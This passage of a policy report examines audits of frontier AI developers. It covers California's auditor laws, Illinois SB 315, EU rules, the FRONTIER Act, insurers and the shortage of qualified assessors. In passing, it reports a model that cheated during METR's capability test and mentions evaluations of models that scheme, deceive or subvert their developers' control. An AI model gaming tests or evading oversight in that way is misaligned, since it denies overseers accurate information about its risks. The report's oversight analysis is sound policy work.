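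### California's register and its verification organisations

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that do different things, although people often describe them as one system. SB 813 creates a title, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for auditors that meet state criteria. AB 1405 creates a register that some auditors will have to join. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

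The enacted text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), defines an independent verification organization as an AI auditor that California's Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the measures and methods behind that assessment. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control.

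Each designated IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarizes its methods and any changes in its funding or governance. It doesn't have to report what it found at any company. An earlier draft required a yearly judgement on whether existing measures were adequate against observed and potential risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), which would have given the legislature much more information.

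AB 1405 is stricter in one respect. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This would probably include a review of whether a large developer followed its published safety framework, because another California law requires such developers to comply with their frameworks. It probably wouldn't include a trial of whether a model helps novices make a weapon. The ban covers conducting an audit as well as selling one, so an unpaid assessor like METR might also have to register.

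An auditor registers without an exam by submitting a description of its services, any certifications it holds, and a procedure that lists the standards it applies. The state publishes this information with a registration number and a statement that it does not endorse any auditor.

The main requirements apply after registration. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, may not audit their own work, and may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company within the past 12 months, had a significant role in the matter under audit. Their reports must describe what they did not assess and any important gaps in access, but the law requires them to give these reports only to the company. A version from early 2026, which AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) preserves, would also have barred auditors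 from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final text lets them start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the state's accountancy board, which investigates under its own procedures. This avoids duplication, but it puts the lightest new burden on the assurers who know least about models.

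The register may also be expensive for its size. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees covered $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. The law caps total fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover it, so the state could pay the difference.

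Illinois requires yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028. California's IVO criteria are due the same year, and its register becomes compulsory a year later. The first auditors under the Illinois law may therefore have no designation from either state.

### Inspecting finished audits

PCAOB inspectors open the files of finished audits, without waiting for a complaint, and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. They visit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. The board can fine a firm, bar individuals or cancel a registration.

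PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had signed off without enough evidence on at least one significant point. Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, these auditors were licensed, had detailed standards, and knew they might be inspected. AI assurers don't yet have licensing, detailed standards or inspections, so it would be surprising if they did better.

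Inspection can fail if firms learn in advance which files will be checked. KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and used them to revise their audit work papers. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. A body that inspects AI assurers would face a similar problem because the field is small and people move between organisations, so it should choose files shortly before each inspection and tell few people.

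The nearest American proposal for an AI counterpart is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) summarises the draft, under which a federal centre would license IVOs, set their qualifications, review their results, refer problems to the Attorney General and suspend or revoke licences. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The draft goes far beyond California's laws. The summary does not mention inspecting the IVOs' own files, which is how the PCAOB finds most of the deficiencies it identifies.

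Inspecting frontier audits could be fairly cheap because there would be so few of them. If six developers each had two audits a year, an inspector could read all 12 files, whereas the PCAOB has to sample. The inspectors would need specialist knowledge and permission to see developers' secrets, but not an organisation the size of the PCAOB, whose yearly budget is about $400 million. With so few audits, inspection looks like a better use of California's money than a large register.

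### Should private verifiers compete?

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious role for private assurers. A government would decide what outcomes it wants, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice.

Like Brundage and colleagues, they think private bodies can hire experts and keep up with the technology more easily than governments can. They add that competition would reward whoever found a cheaper or more accurate way to check a model. The government would need to know only whether each private regulator achieved the required outcomes, which should be easier than knowing how to achieve them.

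Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored SB 813, which began as a version of this idea. In the first draft, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify models. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Certification would have been voluntary, but this protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek it.

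Scholl objects that private verifiers will compete on leniency, as credit rating agencies did. The agencies had official recognition, and the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid them. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. There is also evidence that competition itself made ratings worse. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch, a third large agency, gained market share in corporate ratings, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, which became worse at predicting defaults.

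Hadfield and Clark propose that the government also supervise the verifiers and be able to revoke the licence of any that fails to deliver the required outcomes. A lenient verifier would gain clients for a while, then lose its licence and its business. This works if failures are frequent enough to count. For example, a verifier that approved unsafe self-driving cars would soon have a worse accident record than its rivals.

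Judging verifiers by outcomes works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a strict verifier approves models with a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster, a lenient one approves models with a 1% chance, and each oversees ten models. After seven years, the lenient verifier has about a 50% chance of a clean record, compared with 93% for the strict one. A regulator who waited for outcomes would learn very little in that time, and the evidence might come only after a disaster. For claims about biological weapons or loss of control, supervisors would have to judge verifiers on their work, by inspecting files, repeating audits or giving them models with planted faults.

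So Scholl's objection is right about severe risks unless the supervision is much more active than California's. The enacted laws do meet some of it:

| Safeguard in the enacted laws | Effect on competition over leniency |
|---|---|
| An IVO's pay may not depend on its results (SB 813) | Stops the crudest bargain, but a lenient IVO can still hope for repeat business |
| A court treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive (SB 813) | Makes an easy pass worth less to a developer than under the first draft |
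| Protection for auditors' staff who report misconduct (AB 1405) | Raises the chance of exposure, if staff come forward |
| Suspension of an IVO or removal from the register (both laws) | Raises the cost of exposure, but nobody has a duty to inspect finished audits |

The change to how courts treat audits probably does the most good. Under the first draft, a certificate from the most lenient verifier would have given a developer the same legal protection as one from the strictest. But the change also gives developers less reason to hire an IVO, and under a voluntary scheme, careless developers may not hire one.

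Neither law prevents a developer from approaching several assurers and not disclosing which ones declined. A developer that doesn't like the designated IVOs can also hire an auditor that has only registered. SB 813 lists the criteria that the agency must consider "at a minimum", so the agency could fix part of this without new legislation by adding a criterion that each IVO accept repeat checks of its work and disclose its past refusals. Those additions would answer the rating agency objection better than anything in the current text.

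Business groups objected on other grounds. A later draft of the bill would have put seven commissioners in charge of standards, and the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that they could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, warned that companies would face conflicting state schemes, citing similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. The final law dropped the commission and requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. This was a reasonable answer to both complaints, but it leaves officials to decide what the scheme will contain, and they have not yet done so.

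### A mandate without recognised auditors

New York City requires audits of some AI tools but has no official list of auditors. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias by race and sex within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Auditors need no accreditation, registration or exam, and nobody inspects the audits.

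For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law.

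In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people working under the law and found wide disagreement about what made someone a legitimate auditor. Some auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible department had waited for complaints and received two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

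Recognised auditors would not have fixed the law's narrow scope or weak enforcement. But the comptroller found the violations among the 32 companies by checking files that nobody had complained about. That is a warning for California, whose register also relies on people reporting misconduct. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that software was involved, and someone harmed by a badly audited model is even less likely to know who audited it.

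## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, is the first American state law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. It leaves open who is qualified to conduct them, much as New York City did when it required employers to hire auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

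### What the Illinois auditor must do

Large frontier developers, meaning companies above set thresholds of training compute and annual revenue, must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with section 10 of the act. That section requires them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a transparency report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

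Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could make the audit more useful than it first appears. If a developer announces that its model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section has to determine whether that statement was misleading. A false statement is still lawful if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds, so the auditor could stop once it found reasonable grounds. It would still have to examine the uplift trial as well as the policy.

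The auditor does not need prior approval but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that once hired such an expert might meet this requirement without using one in the audit.

The independence rules are also weak. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The act does not define a financial interest. Shares count, but a consulting contract worth ten times the audit fee might not. The act requires no rotation or cooling-off period, and the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform there.

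The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the act. The clause does not mention interviews or testing the model. The developer may make the auditor read documents on site and restrict note-taking and copying, which could prevent the auditor from keeping records that another auditor could follow. The act protects employees who report certain dangers or violations to state officials, federal authorities or their own managers, but it does not list the auditor among those recipients. Employees who remember the dismissals at OpenAI might reasonably say little when an auditor interviews them.

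The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest among the audit staff. The lead auditor signs it. The act does not require the report to describe what the auditor requested but didn't receive.

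Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The act entitles state officials who ask for the report only to the redacted version, so they would struggle to tell whether a developer had removed an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

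Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for a breach of the audit duty. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so skipping three yearly audits would expose a company to at most $7 million in penalties. That may not deter a developer with billions in revenue, though bad publicity might. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

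The first reports may also take some time to appear. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028, and the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define "generally accepted auditing standards". American accountants use that phrase to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. Another Illinois General Assembly bill defines it that way, by reference to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

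Taken literally, the phrase would apply rules about company accounts to a biological weapons test. It would make more sense to read it as the AICPA's separate attestation standards, which accountants use to report on other subjects, including compliance with laws. Like ISAE 3000, these standards cover planning, evidence and the wording of a conclusion, but not how to test a model. "Best practices" might refer to AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, or only to what most AI auditors are doing by 2028.

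This ambiguity could decide how much work a developer has to pay for. A developer could comply by buying a quick review that ends in "nothing has come to our attention", unless the law is read to require the reasonable assurance that a financial audit gives. SB 315 does not tell any agency to settle the matter. The emergency management agency must report to the legislature by 1 January 2029 and may recommend changes, but the first audits should already be under way by then. Illinois could fix much of this sooner with a short amendment naming an attestation standard and a minimum assurance level.

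Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects to a federal bill, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The same objection applies to SB 315, which requires developers to keep their audit reports and whatever they redact but doesn't list the records they must create. An auditor who asks in December why managers approved a release in March may find no record of their reasons.

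### Support, opposition and the other state laws

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. TechNet, the trade association that had warned California about conflicting state schemes, opposed it. NetChoice, another industry group, testified that there were no recognised audit standards or certified auditors, according to the blog anintent. This is the most serious objection to the law, and it is mostly right about frontier audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the law's late start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise, which partly answers the objection. Supporters can also argue that nobody will pay to write standards until audits are required, but New York City's experience suggests that a mandate alone may not be enough.

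The two developers have commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to support audits. They already publish frameworks and let outside assessors in, so a required audit adds less to their costs than to those of a rival that does neither. Both also want federal rules. OpenAI endorsed a federal requirement for third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has circulated a federal bill that would override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill could therefore replace the Illinois audit that Anthropic supported. It might be stronger in some ways, because evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review the models as well as the company, and would have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours.

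The audit in Illinois's SB 315 has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act otherwise closely resemble SB 315. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but the law doesn't require it to use any. Early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act included yearly audits, but legislators removed them. California later passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

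Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois enacted SB 315 despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws that regulate AI developers. Developers can instead comply with SB 315 by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require audits of how developers report critical safety incidents. Oddly, the Illinois audit doesn't directly cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the act.

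### Europe's rule for outside evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires signatories to have outsiders test their models but not audit the company, whereas Illinois requires a company audit that doesn't have to include a model test. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, which the European Commission enforces.

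The code requires signatories to have adequately qualified outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, its term for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also have agreed to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The code doesn't require a licence or accreditation, so the developer is the first to judge who is qualified.

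A developer may skip the outside tests if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model for the risk in question. It may also skip them if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

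The second exception is reasonable in a field with so few evaluators, but a developer could abuse it. If its call for evaluators offered four days of access and banned publication, good evaluators might all decline, and the developer could truthfully report that it had found nobody. The developer also decides how much the missing evaluation should count against the model. If it would tolerate a 1% risk and estimates 0.5% from its own tests, it could double that estimate to allow for the uncertainty and still release the model.

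The main safeguard is that signatories must explain in their report to the EU's AI Office why no outside evaluator took part. The office could ask to see the call for evaluators and reject the explanation if the terms were unworkable. Requiring developers to publish the call and the replies would be better still, because evaluators could then point out that they had been willing to do the work on normal terms.

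### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has required audits of large technology companies for several years. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. In the 12 months before the audit, an auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the matters being audited. The auditor must also promise not to sell such services for the next 12 months, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

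Most companies published their first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did many of the audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist firm. So a mandate can get audits done on time in a new field, at least when existing firms can adapt their methods to it.

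Auditors reach a conclusion on each obligation and then give one overall opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and most of the first overall opinions were negative. If a platform had 50 obligations and an independent 98% chance of satisfying the auditor on each, it would still have about a 64% chance of a negative opinion. The conclusions on each obligation are therefore much more useful than the overall opinion. A company that gets anything other than a positive opinion has a month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a report explaining what it will change or why it won't. It must publish that report within three months of receiving the audit report.

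The auditors struggled most with vague duties. The act requires platforms to take reasonable and effective measures against systemic risks, such as harm to elections, but there was little agreement on what "effective" meant. Auditors often relied on benchmarks and definitions that the platform supplied. Some also declined to reach conclusions on matters that the Commission was investigating.

Critics had predicted some of this. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), the legal scholar Daphne Keller argued that audits push platforms to focus on what they can count and document, whether or not it matters most to users. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warned that large professional firms could dominate the market and shape what counts as an audit.

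Both concerns apply to Illinois. An auditor can easily count how many transparency reports a developer published on time, and could fill a long report with such checks while barely examining the biology tests. The Illinois wording, "substantially complied", lets a company pass despite one missed deadline. But it also lets the auditor decide how many failures are too many, which makes it harder to compare auditors' opinions on different companies.

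### The FRONTIER Act

The closest federal counterpart to SB 315 is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill grew out of their discussion draft. It would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, in wording that mostly copies the Illinois text. A higher tier of very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

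| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer comply with section 10? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its framework and its handling of risk adequate? |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party | Any competent third party | A licensed IVO, which may subcontract |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, with tighter limits on the developer's security rules |
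| Reports | One for each yearly audit | One for each yearly audit | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |

The bill improves on Illinois's approach in several ways. An official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every developer's framework, which would make it harder to pass an audit by promising very little. A developer that redacted its published audit report would have to give the official the full text. Penalties for breaking the transparency and audit rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. An IVO would have to describe any limits on its access.

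The IVO's central question is much harder than an auditor's. It would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as a model's anticipated benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Suppose people expect a model to bring $200 billion in benefits, and it has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes, even though most people would consider that chance intolerable. At 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. No assurer can currently distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and AI assurers have no special skill at forecasting economic benefits either. A government limit on the risk itself would be a better criterion.

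The bill would also revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the test. The IVO could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. These rules would discourage leniency, but they would also encourage an IVO to list every conceivable weakness in case one later mattered, and a developer might then overlook the urgent ones in a long list.

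The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on auditing, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50, so it would probably end the Illinois audits. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, a Republican, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new ones with little human involvement. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

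Other federal proposals are at an earlier stage. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill would leave states free to set stricter rules, and Maloy says it "brings in an outside set of eyes", as quoted in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would put evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman used the same phrase in September for a promise that OpenAI has not fully kept, and it would need a definition if the proposal became law.

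Campaigners want audits to be compulsory because companies can limit auditors' access when audits are voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made this argument in a letter to Senate leaders in September. One signatory, FAR.AI, does evaluation research and could benefit from more demand for it, but the dispute over Apollo Research's access at OpenAI supports the argument.

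### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September should produce audits sooner than any of these laws. Its signatories are due to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins, though nobody can sue a company for missing the 2026 deadline.

The accord may still gain some legal force from other laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which sometimes includes breaking a public promise. From January 2027, the Illinois ban on misleading statements will also apply to what developers say about how they manage catastrophic risk. A large developer would probably break that law if it falsely announced that an outside auditor had approved its safeguards against such risks. It could avoid this by not announcing anything, so these laws do more to discourage false claims about audits than to bring about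 audits.

### Pressure from buyers and insurers

A customer can require an audit without any new law. Cloud companies that want to sell to US federal agencies generally need security authorisation through a programme called FedRAMP, which relies heavily on recognised independent assessors. Many accept the expense because the government is such a large customer. The government could set a similar condition for frontier models, naming a standard and a minimum assurance level. But it could enforce the condition only by refusing to buy, so a developer with plenty of other customers could turn down the contract. The condition also might not apply to models that a developer uses only internally.

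Insurers have also begun to push companies toward outside audits. Since January 2026, standard policy wording in the United States has let insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. A company that loses this cover may need a special policy, and the seller can require an audit first. The AI Underwriting Company wrote its standard, AIUC-1, partly for this purpose. The standard applies to AI agents that businesses sell or use, and addresses risks such as data leaks, security failures and harmful or unreliable answers. To get a certificate, a company needs technical tests of its agent and an outside audit of its controls, with further tests at least every three months. Schellman is one of the firms that carry out the audits.

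Quarterly testing suits products that change often, and the insurer loses money if the tests miss a common fault. AIUC-1 includes safeguards against catastrophic misuse, but most of it concerns how a business runs a particular agent. A bank could get a certificate for its customer service agent without anyone examining how the developer trained the underlying model. Insurers could also ask developers for evidence about training, but they have little reason to investigate the worst risks because their payouts are capped.

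## How a shortage of assurers limits mandatory audits

Developers will turn to the same small group of assurers to meet the terms of the Illinois law, the White House Accord and the insurers' policies. If there are too few assurers, mandatory audits will be late or shallow. The size of the shortage depends on the type of system, because thousands of people already check AI systems for a living, but few of them could check a frontier model.

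### Many firms, few frontier testers

The UK government estimates over 524 companies worked in Britain's AI assurance market in 2024. They employed about 12,500 people, or about 24 per company, and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. The government thinks this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year. It also reports 161 UK-based assurance firms, without explaining how this relates to the 524. It says independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market.

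Most of this work is very different from a bioweapon trial. BSI, for example, sells a service that checks customers' algorithms and datasets against technical standards, including standards on bias. METR's attempt to test GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the software the model works through, but METR still couldn't get a reliable estimate because the model cheated. A bias auditor with the same access would have had little idea which results to discard.

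Even ordinary assurance firms in Britain say they struggle to find people with all the skills they need. The quality of their products is also uncertain. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

These firms could still check the records and procedures in a frontier audit, but too few people can judge whether a model is dangerous.

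### How fast the specialists are growing

METR had about 35 employees in early August 2026, when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was short of talent, not money. It was advertising jobs at up to $503,000 a year, according to Business Standard. That month it announced $71 million in commitments, enough to pay about 140 people that salary for a year. In October it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reported. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger, and that governments, companies and religious groups have asked METR for help.

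Commercial evaluators are growing faster. Vals AI went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that the company's revenue is already eight times its total for 2025. In *Series A*, Vals AI's founder, Krishnan (2026), argues that investors have put trillions into producing machine intelligence and comparatively little into measuring it. But Vals AI mostly measures how well models do professional work, so its growth adds little to the supply of people who can tell whether a model is hiding its goals.

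Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, does work closer to an assurer's. According to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*, 11 recent system cards for frontier models list it as a security evaluator. It plans to spend part of its new funding on stronger relationships with the laboratories that publish those cards, which makes commercial sense but could compromise its independence if it became an auditor.

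Specialists also have other work. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as the organisation's "second priority", behind research into whether and how future models will scheme against their developers. Apollo also sells a tool for monitoring coding agents and has a policy team. Its San Francisco office had three people in May and hoped to reach ten or more by the end of the year. Apollo has promised OpenAI a team twice as large as the San Francisco office was in May, although staff from London could fill some of the places.

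An assurer that examines each company in more depth will cover fewer companies unless it hires more staff. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluations in 2025, three of them done without the company's involvement, and only two between January and late September 2026. During those months of 2026, METR's staff worked on larger jobs instead, including the Hugging Face inquiry and a risk report that covered four developers.

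### A rough estimate of demand

The number of assessors that compulsory audits would need can be estimated in person-years:

developers × risk areas × people per team × months ÷ 12

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work. All four claims it will check concern models that subvert their developers' control, so the pilot counts as one risk area at one developer in the estimate.

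The estimate assumes eight developers, two more than signed the White House Accord, and four risk areas. The number of areas is based on the outside tests that OpenAI arranged for GPT-5, which covered long-running autonomy, scheming and deception, laboratory planning in biology, and offensive hacking. Covering every area for every developer would take 32 assessments, or 64 person-years, per round. The table changes one part of the estimate at a time.

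| Change to the estimate | Calculation | Person-years per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 4 × 6 × 4 ÷ 12 | 64 |
| Three people stay for six weeks | 8 × 4 × 3 × 1.5 ÷ 12 | 12 |
| Only three developers | 3 × 4 × 6 × 4 ÷ 12 | 24 |
| Only two risk areas | 8 × 2 × 6 × 4 ÷ 12 | 32 |
| Fifteen developers | 15 × 4 × 6 × 4 ÷ 12 | 120 |
| Teams stay all year | 8 × 4 × 6 × 12 ÷ 12 | 192 |

The six-week version takes its length from Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, but its team size of three is a guess. This version needs less than a fifth of the people in the main estimate, so there may already be enough assessors for short reviews, but probably not for teams that stay for months.

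The main estimate could be too low because Apollo had already tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, and a team new to the company would need longer. Transluce also regards its six weeks of work as a first step, and plans a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

On the other hand, assessors can reuse their methods. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how, for its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. For misalignment, METR thinks assessing a company periodically is much more promising than assessing each model at release. Some of the eight developers may also not need all four assessments, if their models are well behind the leaders'.

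Each audit may also require more work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI R&D abilities are getting harder to measure. A METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, a yearly audit would have to cover about twice as much change as before.

### Allowing for conflicts of interest

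Assessors can't spend the whole year on audits, because their teams also have to develop methods, train recruits, negotiate access and take holidays. Suppose 150 people worldwide could do this work outside the developers, and conflict-of-interest rules bar 30% of them from every audit. If each of the remaining 105 spends 60% of the year on audits, they supply 63 person-years, just short of the 64 needed. The figure of 150 is invented, but METR's size suggests that it isn't unreasonably low. If two-thirds of a staff of 50 were assessors who spent 60% of their time on audits, METR could supply 20 person-years, less than a third of the 64 needed.

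The 30% may overstate the loss, because most conflicts concern only one company. A researcher who left OpenAI last year shouldn't audit OpenAI but could audit Google. But Google may not want to show its training methods to someone who might return to a rival. OpenAI's rules for assessors, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The more developers restrict where assessors can work next, the fewer assessments each person can do.

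### When a duty exceeds the supply

Suppose a law requires 64 person-years of auditing a year and assurers can supply 40. Fees rise first. Higher fees do little to reduce demand, because a developer with billions in revenue would rather pay three times the normal price than break the law. They attract more people to the field, but those people take time to train, and meanwhile the richest developers get the best teams.

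If fees don't clear the market, developers wait. The backlog grows by 24 person-years a year, so after two years it is 48 person-years, which would take everyone in the field more than 14 months to clear. An opinion that arrives after such a wait has little practical use for a model that was replaced within a few months.

Assurers can avoid a queue by doing less on each job. If they spread 40 person-years over 32 assessments, each assessment gets 1.25 person-years instead of two, and a team of six would leave after two and a half months instead of four. This is probably the worst outcome because it is the hardest to notice, since a shallow opinion can look much like a thorough one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that if evaluators get too few resources, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much".

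A shortage also concentrates the work in fewer organisations. The programme notes for ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* already refer to "METR's monopoly on trust". If one organisation examines every developer, a weakness in its methods affects every audit opinion. A regulator would also find it hard to punish that organisation for careless work, since suspending it would stop most of the audits in the country.

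The government can instead reduce the demand by postponing the deadline or by granting waivers, as the EU's code of practice does when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The government has a strong reason to do either if strict enforcement would keep useful products off the market.

### Notified bodies for medical devices

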